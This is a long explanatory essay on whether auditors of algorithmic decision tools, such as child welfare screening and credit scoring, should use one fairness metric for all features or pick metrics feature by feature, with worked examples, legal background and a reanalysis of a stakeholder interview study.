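# Choosing fairness metrics feature by feature or using one metric for all in algorithmic decision support

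## Fairness metrics, features and the choice between one metric and several

A child welfare agency that screens abuse reports with the help of an algorithm may want to check whether the algorithm is fair by race and by the child's age. It could use one formula for measuring fairness across every characteristic it cares about, or one formula for race and another for age. The choice matters because there are many such formulas, and the same algorithm is often fair by one and unfair by another.

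In algorithmic decision support, software produces a score, and a person weighs it and decides. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020), a survey on how to choose among fairness formulas, gives the example of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a US county uses in its child welfare work. Banks rate loan applicants similarly. To turn a score into a yes or a no, the agency or bank sets a cut-off above which the system flags a case or approves a loan. The cut-off can change; in child welfare, Makhlouf and colleagues note, it may depend on how many foster places are free. Most fairness checks use the system's predictions at one cut-off, so their results can change when the cut-off does. They also don't measure what the person does with the score.

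### Features, base rates and errors

A feature is a recorded characteristic of a person or case, whether or not the model uses it. The German credit data, a set of 1,000 loan applicants often used in fairness research, has 20 features, including the purpose of the loan, the applicant's savings and whether the applicant has a telephone. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, count only age and gender as protected features, meaning that anti-discrimination law restricts decisions based on them. Which features are protected varies by country and field. Fairness checks are not mathematically limited to protected features, so an auditor can compare applicants who want a car loan with those who want an education loan as easily as men with women.

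The base rate of a group is the share of its members who actually have the outcome that the model predicts. For a screening tool, this is the share of referred children who are at high risk. A positive prediction means only that the model predicts the outcome, which is bad news for a family under screening but good news for a loan applicant rated creditworthy. In screening, a true positive is a flagged case that is high-risk, and a false positive is a flagged case that is not. The true positive rate is the share of all high-risk cases that the tool flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all other cases that it flags.

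Calculating these rates requires knowing who was actually at high risk. Child welfare records usually contain weaker evidence, such as whether an investigator substantiated an allegation of maltreatment.

### Group metrics on 200 referrals

A fairness metric is a formula that measures how far a system departs from one definition of fairness. The most common ones compare groups using only simple counts. For example, a hypothetical tool might screen 100 referrals from each of two groups, X and Y.

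| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 100 | 100 |
| Truly high risk | 40 | 20 |
| True positives | 32 | 16 |
| False positives | 12 | 16 |
| All flags | 44 | 32 |
| True positive rate | 32/40 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 12/60 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Share of referrals with a flag | 44% | 32% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 32/44 = 72.7% | 16/32 = 50% |

In the formulas below, F = 1 means the tool flags the case, H = 1 means the case is truly high risk, and G is the group.

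*Statistical parity*, or demographic parity, requires equal rates of a given prediction across groups: P(F = 1 | G = X) = P(F = 1 | G = Y). The tool's rates are 44% and 32%, so it does not meet this requirement. Whether the gap is acceptable depends on the disparity limit, which is the largest departure from the ideal value that the agency will accept. The gap of 12 percentage points is too wide under a limit of 10 but acceptable under a limit of 15.

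Pessach and Shmueli (2020) raise the standard objection to statistical parity, that a fully accurate model can fail it when base rates differ. In the table, a tool that made no mistakes would flag 40 cases in X and 20 in Y. That gap of 20 points is wider than the gap for the tool shown, which does make mistakes. The case for statistical parity is strongest where the recorded outcome may be unreliable. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of arrest records, which partly reflect where the police patrol. They think equal rates of positive predictions would be meaningless for child maltreatment. But they also report that callers refer non-white families to the Allegheny hotline at a much higher rate than white families, which is a reason to distrust some of that data too.

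*Equalized odds* requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(F = 1 | H = h, G = X) = P(F = 1 | H = h, G = Y) for both h = 1 and h = 0. The tool passes, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in each group. *Equal opportunity* requires only equal true positive rates, so the tool passes that too, and would still pass if it wrongly flagged 48 of the 60 lower-risk cases in X instead of 12. An error-free tool satisfies both metrics whatever the base rates. But both are calculated as if the record of who was truly at high risk were accurate, so if that record is biased, the metrics are biased too.

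The *outcome test*, also known as predictive parity, requires the same share of positive predictions to be correct in each group: P(H = 1 | F = 1, G = X) = P(H = 1 | F = 1, G = Y). The tool clearly fails this test, since nearly three quarters of flagged cases from X involve a high-risk child, compared with only half of those from Y. The cause is the difference in base rates. Group Y has 80 lower-risk cases to X's 60, so the same false positive rate of 20% produces more false alarms in Y, which also has half as many high-risk cases to flag correctly. Unequal base rates bring several pairs of metrics into conflict like this, and outside trivial cases no redesign of the tool removes the conflict.

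Which of these metrics suits child welfare is debatable, even within a single survey. Makhlouf and colleagues favour the outcome test for predicting maltreatment because a flag can lead to a child being placed in foster care and so should be correct. But elsewhere they judge a missed case to be more damaging than a false alarm, and the outcome test does not account for missed cases.

*Conditional statistical parity* is statistical parity among people who share a value of some accepted factor, such as the same savings level: P(F = 1 | L = l, G = X) = P(F = 1 | L = l, G = Y) for every value l of the factor L. Suppose the agency accepts earlier referrals as a legitimate reason for concern, and 60 of the families in X and 30 of those in Y have had one. Among these families, the tool flags 36 of the 60 in X and 18 of the 30 in Y, or 60% of each group. Among the rest, it flags 8 of 40 in X and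 14 of 70 in Y, or 20% of each. The totals are still 44 and 32, so the tool fails statistical parity but passes the conditional version. Which result matters depends on whether earlier referrals should be an accepted factor. If neighbours report one group more readily than the other, conditioning on earlier referrals hides the effect of that difference.

### Tests that work on individual records

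Counts by group can look balanced while the tool treats two nearly identical children differently. Another family of checks therefore works record by record.

The simplest fairness metric is *unawareness*, which requires that the model not use the feature as an input. It is a rule about how to build the model, so nobody can verify it from the predictions alone. Its well-known weakness is that other features can stand in for the missing one, as when a home address reveals a good deal about race.

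The *flip test* measures the share of people whose prediction stays the same when one feature is changed and all others are held fixed. An auditor takes each of the 200 records, switches the group from X to Y or the reverse, and runs the tool again. If 190 predictions stay the same, the result is 95%. A model that satisfies unawareness scores 100%, because changing a feature the model doesn't use can't change its predictions. The flip test is therefore no better than unawareness at detecting features that stand in for others.

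Luo and colleagues, like others, call this measure counterfactual fairness, but the name originally referred to a different idea. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) asked whether the prediction would be the same if the person had belonged to another group and everything that follows from group membership had also changed. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant. Gender influences job opportunities, so a male applicant's female counterpart would probably not have the same income. The calculation needs a causal model, which is a set of equations specifying which features affect which. The analyst infers the unobserved background factors from the person's actual record, sets the feature to its other value, and then works out what the rest of the record and the prediction would have been.

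The two tests can give opposite results. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from whether a driver owns a red car. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents than anyone else. A model that uses only the colour of the car passes the flip test because race is not an input, but it charges members of that race more and fails the causal test. A linear model that uses both colour and race can subtract the part of the preference for red cars that is unrelated to aggression. That model passes the causal test but fails the flip test, since changing the race while keeping the car red changes the price. The causal test requires a causal model, which rests on strong assumptions that the data may not be able to settle. The flip test needs only the model and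 a spreadsheet, which probably explains some of its appeal.

*Consistency* is the degree to which people with similar records receive the same prediction. In the version that Luo and colleagues use, an auditor finds each person's five nearest neighbours in the data and takes the difference between the person's prediction (1 or 0) and the neighbours' average prediction. Consistency is 1 minus the mean of these differences. If the tool flags a child and four of the child's five neighbours, the difference for that child is 0.2. The formula doesn't use groups, so it yields one number for the whole tool. An agency that chose consistency "for race" and consistency "for age" would get the same number twice unless it altered the formula.

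Checking each feature separately can miss larger gaps between intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more features at once. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a system grants the favourable outcome to 50% of white men, 40% of non-white men, 30% of white women and 20% of non-white women. If the four groups are of equal size, the gap is 20 points between men and women and 10 points between white and non-white people, but 30 points between white men and non-white women.

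### Uniform and feature-specific choice

A uniform choice applies the same fairness metric, or the same set of metrics, to every feature being assessed. A feature-specific choice allows each feature to have its own metric. An agency that calculates both statistical parity and equalized odds for race and for age has made a uniform choice, even though it uses two metrics.

Suppose that X and Y in the table are two races, and that the tool happens to produce the same counts for younger and older children. If the agency uses equalized odds for both features, the tool passes on both, and if it uses the outcome test for both, the tool fails on both. If the agency uses equalized odds for race and the outcome test for age, the tool passes on race and fails on age by 22.7 points, even though the counts are identical. The agency would have to justify the different verdicts by some difference between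 race and age, because the tool's results are the same for both. Interview studies that put this choice to people outside the profession have found different answers. Participants in Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021) mostly gave the same answers across features when asked about child maltreatment prediction, whereas those in the study by Luo and colleagues tailored their metrics to the feature when they assessed a credit model.

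### What developers usually do

Developers mostly consider only a few features and apply the same metric or set of metrics to each, a habit Luo and colleagues describe as "one-size-fits-all". In their description, an expert picks a protected feature such as gender and perhaps adds race or age. Sometimes the metric comes from the organisation's standard set or its previous evaluation.

In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 341 publications on reducing bias, of which 324 ran experiments. They counted 109 different metrics in those experiments. The average publication used two, and 45% used only one, so they could not vary the metric by feature. Researchers also favoured a few metrics. Statistical parity, measured as a difference, appeared in 136 publications and equal opportunity in 91, while the flip test appeared in seven and consistency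 in four.

Studies that use several fairness metrics could match them to features, but they usually calculate every metric for every feature. Chen and colleagues, who criticise their field for mostly treating one protected feature at a time, took two protected features from each of five datasets and applied the same three metrics throughout. That makes sense in an experiment meant to compare 11 methods of reducing bias, because changing the metrics would undermine the comparison. An agency using one tool to help make decisions about families has less reason to keep the metrics the same across features.

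Published advice usually matches the fairness metric to the situation in which a tool is used. Makhlouf and colleagues, for example, offer 13 criteria and a decision diagram for choosing a suitable metric for a scenario such as hiring or maltreatment prediction. But one criterion is whether base rates are equal across groups, and for a single tool they may be equal between sexes but differ between age groups, so the suitable metric may differ between the two features.

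Research practice is only indirect evidence about systems in use. Of the publications in the survey by Hort and colleagues, 77% tested their methods on the same dataset from the 1994 US census. Interviews with practitioners suggest that many teams never reach the stage of matching metrics to features. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 software practitioners, whose work spanned 23 countries, for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. Some practitioners at first confused fairness with accuracy. They reported unclear definitions and limited support for metrics, and teams often prioritized model performance and deadlines over fairness.

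Lending is different because US lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for about fifty years. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders carry out this duty. Lenders begin with something close to unawareness, reviewing the model's inputs to remove protected features and look for proxies. Some institutions keep red, yellow and green lists of permissible inputs. For the riskiest models, lenders then compare results across groups. They usually use the adverse impact ratio, a version of statistical parity that divides one group's approval rate by another's, and the standardized mean difference, which compares average scores. One lawyer's institution instead compared predicted default rates with each group's historical default rates and treated the model as low risk if it did not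 widen the gap.

Practice varies considerably from firm to firm. The interviewees attributed this partly to regulators, who have never prescribed a metric. There is much less evidence that firms vary the metric by feature, and for most protected features the question does not come up. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, sex, age and other characteristics, but one engineer told Black and colleagues that testing mostly meant race and sex. Firms were "not very interested" in developing tests for the others because they believed regulators were content with what they already did. Regulatory pressure has weakened since the interviews, because the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalized a rule that removes liability for disparate impact, meaning unjustified differences in results between groups, from the regulation that implements the Act.

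## Reasons to vary the metric by feature and reasons to keep one

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, already treats features differently. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. But a lender may use age to predict repayment if its scoring system is statistically sound and gives applicants aged 62 or over at least as many points for their age as the most favoured younger group. Lenders may also consider immigration status and whether the applicant's home has a telephone, but not whether the applicant has a listed number.

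In terms of fairness metrics, this is unawareness for race and sex and a one-sided flip test for age. Changing an applicant's age from 50 to 65 may raise the score but must not lower it.

The current text of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. It ends liability for disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and limits special credit programmes, according to a law firm's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (Husch Blackwell, 2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the new rule on 29 October. The legal news service Law360 counts this as the second suit, in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. None of the three changes concerns the special treatment of age, so that treatment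 will probably survive whatever the courts decide.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 makes a similar distinction. An organisation can defend treating someone less favourably because of age by showing that the treatment is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act has no such general defence for direct discrimination by race or sex. Its rules on services and public functions do not protect people under 18 from age discrimination, so under those rules a screening tool could score infants and teenagers differently without justification.

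In medicine, the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, published in 2023, estimate a person's risk of heart disease and stroke. They have separate versions for women and men but don't use race. The older equations they replace also had separate versions for Black and white patients.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, takes the uniform approach. Since 2023, employers using such tools have had to publish the results of an independent audit. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, dividing each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio, and it leaves out age and disability. Many practitioners judge such ratios by the "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring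 Fairness* argues that this is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it is too crude a test, often flagging harmless practices and missing harmful ones.

Most rules that distinguish between features govern whether a system may use a feature as an input. None requires, say, equal opportunity for age and statistical parity for race. The rules are good evidence that lawmakers and doctors see relevant differences between features, but much weaker evidence that those differences should decide which error rates an auditor compares.

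### What can set one feature apart from another

People may accept a difference in base rates for one feature and object to it for another. Suppose people who borrow to buy a car default more often than people who borrow for education. Few would object if the bank approved a smaller share of car loans, and statistical parity by loan purpose would force it to ignore a real difference in risk. A difference by race is harder to accept because earlier discrimination may have caused it. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, calls acting on such a difference "compounding injustice". Her example is a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, partly from schooling. If Black defendants left school early because their schools were inferior, relying on the prediction makes past unfair treatment a reason to treat them worse today. She contrasts this with a disease that is more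 common in one of two random groups, the Greens and the Blues, where there is no such history.

But whether a difference is acceptable depends on its cause, not on the feature alone. Hellman also considers prisoners who were abused as children, and supposes that they reoffend more often. A parole board that counts the abuse against them compounds an injustice, even though having been abused is not a protected feature. A gap in default rates between men and women might come partly from unequal pay and partly from different kinds of borrowing, so somebody has to investigate the causes.

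Recorded outcomes may also be less reliable for one feature than for another. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a healthcare model that predicted patients' future medical spending from their past spending. It was biased against African Americans, who had spent less than white patients. Spending is a poor measure of need when some patients have less access to care. For a feature unrelated to access, such as blood group, the same records might be adequate.

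The agency could instead fix the records and leave the metric alone. Hellman partly agrees, since she thinks a large disparity in errors is itself a reason to spend money on better data. She cites the legal scholar Sandra Mayson's advice that crime predictors should count only arrests for serious violence, which are probably more reliable than arrests in general. But better records don't always exist. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues that some risks may be impossible to measure without racial distortion, and that such risks cannot justify state coercion. If she is right about a particular risk, no choice of metric would justify basing coercion on a tool that predicts it.

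Causation is another reason to vary the metric by feature. A newborn's age contributes to the danger the newborn is in, since a baby depends on adults for everything. Most people would think it strange to hide the age from a tool meant to estimate that danger. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier surveys in which people found the use of a feature fairer if they thought it was relevant, a cause of the outcome, or something the person had chosen. In the paper's own survey, 329 people rated eight features used in bail decisions, including age, gender and race. Left-leaning respondents generally rated the use of features as less fair than right-leaning respondents did, but people across the political spectrum ranked the features in a consistent order.

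Leaving out an informative feature can hurt the people the omission is meant to protect. Hellman cites researchers who warn that tools that ignore sex may overestimate women's likelihood of reoffending. However, this argument is only relevant to whether the model should use the feature. An auditor who knows that age is a cause of risk still has to decide whether to compare age groups by true positive rate or by the share of flags that are correct.

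Which error does more harm could also differ, although it usually depends on the decision and not on the person. Hellman compares airport security with criminal trials. Searching an innocent traveller does little harm and missing a terrorist can lead to many deaths, so screeners accept a lot of false positives. Convicting an innocent person is so grave that, by a traditional principle of English law, it is better to let ten guilty people go free than to convict one innocent person. A feature matters here only if the same error harms some of its groups more than others. Age is a plausible example in child welfare, because an injury that an older child would survive can kill an infant, and an infant can't tell a teacher about abuse.

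The last reason to vary the metric by feature is the law, which may be the only reason that matters in practice for a lender. It is a weak moral argument, because the rule on disparate impact changed in July 2026 while what is fair to borrowers presumably stayed the same.

### Arguments for a single metric

If a reason counts for one group, it should count for every group in the same position. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, build a principle on this thought. They ask the reader to imagine that courts convict 30% of innocent Black men but 20% of innocent white men, and that 80% of boys in need receive welfare but only 70% of girls in need. The complaint is the same in both cases, though one is about race and the other about sex. In symbols, the principle is

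E(U | G = g, J = j) = E(U | G = g′, J = j)

for all groups g and g′ and every value of j. Here U is the benefit or harm that a person receives, and J is whatever justifies giving people unequal amounts of it, such as need, responsibility or merit. People with the same J should be able to expect the same U, whatever their group.

The principle covers only groups that are "socially salient", meaning that membership affects how people deal with one another in many areas of life. A gap between people born on odd and even dates doesn't count. On this view a bank should apply the same standard to race, sex and probably age, but it has no duty to test for fairness by loan purpose.

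A related worry is that a weaker test for one feature means weaker protection for some people. Hellman imagines a court that convicts white defendants only if their guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, but convicts Black defendants if their guilt is more likely than not. That is plainly discrimination, and she argues that an algorithm discriminates in the same way if it balances false positives and false negatives differently for each race. Choosing metrics feature by feature can similarly give people less protection on one feature than on another. Suppose an agency compares both kinds of error by race, but for parents' disability it checks only that the model doesn't use disability as an input. If the model wrongly flags disabled parents twice as often as other parents because it uses records of benefit payments, the agency's checks will not reveal it.

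Hellman's own article contains a partial reply. She describes an exam in which an A or a C is about equally reliable for both sexes, but 22 of 38 well-prepared men get a C, compared with 6 of 66 well-prepared women. She thinks such an imbalance suggests unfairness more strongly when it affects a group that has suffered discrimination, because biased data and compounded injustice are then more likely explanations. US law protects men and women symmetrically, and she leaves open whether a measure of fairness should do the same. The same gap can therefore be stronger evidence of unfairness for one group than for another, which is a good reason to investigate some gaps more closely but not to leave the others unmeasured.

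Overlap between features strengthens the case for using one metric. Loi and colleagues discuss a grader who is worse at marking young students' papers, in a society where one religious group is younger than the other. The errors depend on age but fall more heavily on the younger religious group. They hold that this still matters morally if the link between age and religion is a lasting fact about the society. An agency that tolerates a gap by age may therefore also be tolerating one by race without having decided to.

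Using one metric for every feature also leaves less room for manipulation, since a developer who can pick a metric for each feature after seeing the results can pick the ones the tool passes. It makes results easier to compare as well. A reader of the New York audits can compare the ratio for sex with the ratio for race, or one employer's ratios with another's.

But equal numbers don't necessarily mean equal unfairness. Hedden (2021) shows this with a thought experiment in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts heads for everyone whose label is above 0.5. In the example, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict.

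| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share predicted heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are correct | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and makes the best possible predictions, so it seems perfectly fair. Yet it fails statistical parity, equalized odds and the outcome test because the coins in Room A are easier to predict, even though the rooms have equal base rates.

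Hedden examines eleven statistical criteria and finds that the algorithm can violate all of them except calibration within groups. This criterion requires that, in every group, 30% of the people who score 0.3 turn out to have the outcome, and likewise for other scores. Hedden concludes that only this criterion could be a requirement of fairness. If so, calibration within groups would be the one metric to use for every feature, and the other criteria would serve only as clues to unfairness.

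Hertweck (2023) disputes this conclusion in *People are not coins*, which summarises a reply she wrote with three colleagues. They argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden admits that the rooms are unlike races, since nobody has oppressed the people of room B, and being in a room doesn't affect one's coin, while race does influence the features people end up with. He answers that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness. This is correct, but an agency needs to know which gaps to worry about in its own data, and calibration is a weak guide because it relies on the recorded outcomes. If the records overstate the risk in one group, a tool can be perfectly calibrated to the error. Hellman objects that equal predictive accuracy concerns what to believe about someone with a given score, whereas fairness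 is mostly about how to treat them.

Hedden also allows that failing the other criteria may be evidence of unfairness. The strength of that evidence depends on the base rates and on how many clear and unclear cases each group has, both of which can differ from feature to feature. So someone who accepts his argument could still take a gap in false positive rates more seriously for race than for age.

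### One rule that can select different metrics

The reasons for varying the metric and for keeping one are easier to reconcile once the moral standard is separated from the metric used to check it. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) work out the assumptions behind each metric. They start from equality of opportunity, the idea that people's prospects should depend on things they can fairly be held accountable for and not on arbitrary circumstances. They subtract what a person deserves from what the person gets, and call a model fair if equally deserving people in different groups have the same chances of getting more or less than they deserve. Different assumptions about what people deserve give different metrics.

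| Metric | What a person is assumed to deserve | What counts as the benefit or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The same as everyone else | The prediction |
| Equalized odds | Whatever fits the true outcome | The prediction |
| Outcome test, for both positive and negative predictions | Whatever fits the prediction | The true outcome |

The last row looks odd, but the law treats drunk drivers in a similar way. It punishes them for the risk they take, although only some of them crash. Heidari and colleagues argue that differences in luck between equally risky drivers shouldn't affect what they deserve. They also report that, in a test on real data, using a metric whose assumptions did not hold could severely harm the disadvantaged group.

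Loi and colleagues use their principle to choose between the last two rows. In their first example, a city gives families cash to keep children in school. The benefit is the cash, which is justified if the child would otherwise drop out, so the principle requires equalized odds. In the second, a company recommends whether amateur drivers should try Formula 1 racing. The real benefit or harm is the outcome, and the recommendation justifies unequal outcomes, so the principle requires the outcome test. Many decisions fit neither pattern, and the principle doesn't require either metric for them.

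A maltreatment screening tool looks more like the first case. The flag itself affects the family, and the child's true level of risk justifies the flag, which points to equalized odds. This step is open to dispute, since Makhlouf and colleagues prefer the outcome test here. The choice of metric depends on the type of decision rather than on race or age, so it is so far the same for every feature.

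One reason to vary the metric by feature is that the outcome record can be biased for one feature but not another. In the school example, Loi and colleagues assume that the record of who dropped out isn't biased in favour of either group. Where the record is biased, a tool can satisfy equalized odds for the recorded outcomes without satisfying it for true risk.

There is a way to test equalized odds for true risk indirectly. Write b for a group's true base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The share of the group that the tool flags is

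TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b).

If the tool really satisfies equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, and the gap between their flag rates is

(TPR − FPR) × (difference in true base rates).

If the true base rates are equal, a tool that satisfies equalized odds must also satisfy statistical parity. An agency that distrusts its records for race, but has good reason to think the true rates are similar, can therefore use statistical parity for race and equalized odds for age to check the same standard.

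Put as questions to ask about each feature, the rule might look like this:

1. May the feature inform the prediction? If not, require unawareness and look for other features that stand in for it.
2. Is the recorded outcome equally trustworthy across the feature's groups? If it is, the agency can use equal opportunity, equalized odds or the outcome test. If it isn't, the agency should compare flag rates or find better records.
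3. Do base rates differ for acceptable reasons? If they do, statistical parity will penalise correct predictions. If they don't, a gap in flag rates needs defending even when the predictions are accurate.
4. Which error does most harm? Missed cases point to equal opportunity and false alarms to a comparison of false positive rates. If both are serious, equalized odds covers them.

Heidari and colleagues leave it to experts and the people affected to decide which features a person is accountable for. They also mention the economist John Roemer's proposal that societies decide this democratically.

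### Family race and victim age

Most agencies would say that a model should not use race. Hellman argues that US law forbids a different cut-off for each race but may permit a model to use race in deciding which other features to rely on. Housing instability, for instance, might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black ones. An agency that used race this way would have to drop unawareness, which bars a model from using race.

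The second question raises more problems. The racial skew in calls to the Allegheny hotline may carry over into investigators' judgements. Suppose two racial groups each have 100 referrals, and 20 children in each group are truly at high risk. Investigators record the first group correctly. In the second group, they identify the 20 high-risk cases but also wrongly substantiate allegations against 10 low-risk families. A tool trained on these records flags 80% of the cases recorded as high-risk and 10% of the rest.

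| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as high-risk | 20 | 30 |
| Flags among these | 16 | 24 |
| Flags among the rest | 8 of 80 | 7 of 70 |
| All flags | 24 | 31 |
| False positive rate according to the records | 10% | 10% |
| True false positive rate | 8/80 = 10% | 15/80 = 19% |

According to the records, the tool satisfies equalized odds perfectly. But if it flags wrongly recorded families as often as correctly recorded ones, it actually flags low-risk families in the second group almost twice as often as those in the first. Statistical parity does reveal the problem, because flag rates differ by 7 percentage points.

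However, a tool with accurate records would show the same 7-point gap in flag rates if the true base rates differed by 10 points, since (0.8 − 0.1) × 10 = 7. An agency therefore can't tell from flag rates alone whether the gap comes from inaccurate records or a true difference in base rates. It would need outside evidence, such as hospital records of serious injuries or a second review of a sample of cases by people who can't see the family's race. Without that evidence, it could at least estimate the largest true difference it finds believable and treat any wider gap in flag rates as a failure.

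If some of the difference in risk is real, the third question arises. Poverty and past discrimination may have put more children in one group in danger. Hellman's argument then gives reasons both for and against equalizing flag rates. Investigating these families more often may compound an injustice, but forcing the rates to be equal may leave endangered children without help. Mayson argues that the state should answer risk with support instead of restraint wherever it can. A higher flag rate is much easier to defend if a flag brings childcare and help with rent than if it brings an investigator who can remove the child. What a flag leads to also matters for the fourth question. As long as flags lead to investigations, false alarms do serious harm, so an agency should not look only at missed cases.

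The answers are mostly easier for the victim's age. Age may inform the prediction, since it affects how much danger a child is in, and the base rates differ for a reason that few people would call unjust. Statistical parity is a bad choice here. If 40 of 100 referred infants and 20 of 100 older children are at high risk, a tool that flags 30 in each group must miss at least 10 infants in danger and flag at least 10 older children who are safe. Since a missed infant may die, equal opportunity is a natural minimum, and an agency might reasonably want a higher true positive rate for infants than for teenagers. That would not be the kind of double standard that Hellman condemns, because missing an infant at high risk does more harm.

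The answer to the second question is less reassuring than it seems, even for age. Teachers see schoolchildren nearly every day and must report suspected abuse in much of the United States, while a baby may go weeks without seeing anyone outside the family. If investigators miss more cases among infants, the recorded true positive rate for infants will be higher than the real one. An agency that found evidence of this would have to trust equal opportunity less for age, just as it trusts equalized odds less for race.

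One way to tell whether an agency is following one rule or choosing the metrics it likes is to ask what finding would make it change the metric for a feature. The agency should be able to name one, and it should accept the same finding as a reason to change the metric for any other feature. For example, if it uses statistical parity for race because it distrusts the records, and a review shows that the records are sound, it should switch to equalized odds for race, even if the tool passes statistical parity and would fail equalized odds.

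## What parents and social workers said about child maltreatment prediction

Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have made most of the arguments about which features deserve different treatment. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021) asked 12 people with a stake in child welfare screening about this. Eight were social work students, five of whom had also worked as social workers, and the other four were parents.

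Cheng and colleagues recruited the social workers and students through the social work departments of four US public universities, and used their own social media accounts and parents' groups to find the parents, so the participants were not a cross-section of the public. Ten of the 12 participants were women, six were white and one was Black. Two of the four parents had only adult children. The paper labels the social workers and students S1 to S8 and the parents P1 to P4.

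The interviews were video calls of about 90 minutes each. Cheng and colleagues modelled the task on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which call screeners in Allegheny County started using in August 2016. The county's records are too sensitive to show to outsiders, so participants saw synthetic records based on the real ones. The researchers also replaced the tool's score with a label of high-risk or low-risk.

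Participants explored the records in software with three views. The first showed bar charts of the tool's performance by group, for a feature and performance measure the participant chose. The second showed two cases side by side. The third plotted all cases by similarity to one reference case, and participants could change how much each feature counted towards similarity.

In the interviews, participants first saw pairs of cases with the tool's predictions hidden and said whether both cases in a pair should receive the same prediction. Interviewers asked about fairness metrics during this stage. Participants then saw the predictions, looked for cases that the tool had treated unfairly and ranked the features by importance.

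### Three metrics for five features

Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether a fair tool should satisfy each of three metrics: unawareness, statistical parity and equalized odds. They explained equalized odds as being equally accurate at identifying low-risk and high-risk cases in each group. They asked about each metric for five features: the victim's age, the victim's gender, the family's race, the family's use of public assistance and the perpetrator's gender. Each participant was asked 15 yes-or-no questions, and each metric received 60 answers.

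| Answers in favour | Victim age | Victim gender | Other three features | All five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 24 of 36 | 40 of 60 (66.7%) |
| Statistical parity | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 16 of 36 | 26 of 60 (43.3%) |
| Unawareness | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 17 of 36 | 25 of 60 (41.7%) |

The paper's text lists six supporters of unawareness for each of the four features other than age, but that would make the total 26, not 25. One of those four counts should be five, probably the one for public assistance.

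Equalized odds had the most support, but the 40 answers in its favour came from only eight of the 12 participants, because every participant gave the same answer about it for all five features. Even if the 12 were a random sample, eight out of 12 would be compatible with true support of anywhere from about 35% to 90%. Cheng and colleagues also note that when earlier researchers asked members of the public about criminal risk and skin cancer screening, statistical parity, rather than equalized odds, came closest to people's idea of fairness.

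Participants could accept any number of the three metrics for each feature, from none to all. On average, they accepted 1.75 for the victim's gender but only 1.1 for the victim's age. Because they never had to choose between metrics, their answers don't show which one they would keep if the tool could not satisfy all three. Luo and colleagues describe the result as a consistent preference for a metric across features, which is a stronger claim than these questions can support.

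### How uniform the answers were

Cheng and colleagues conclude that participants answered consistently across features. For each metric, the researchers counted how many of a participant's five answers were the same, and the average was about 4.4, or 87.8%.

That sounds close to complete agreement, but the scale doesn't start at zero. With five yes-or-no answers, at least three must be the same. Someone who answered by flipping a coin would give five identical answers in 2 of the 32 possible sequences, four in 10 of them and three in 20, for an average of

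(2 × 5 + 10 × 4 + 20 × 3) / 32 = 110/32 ≈ 3.4.

The range that matters is therefore from 3.4 to 5.

Equalized odds also raises the average. Twelve people answering about three metrics gives 36 sets of five answers, or 180 answers in all, and 87.8% of 180 is 158. The 12 sets on equalized odds were completely uniform and account for 60 of the 158. The other 24 sets account for the remaining 98, so the average for statistical parity and unawareness is

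98/24 ≈ 4.1.

This is about two fifths of the way from coin-flipping to complete uniformity.

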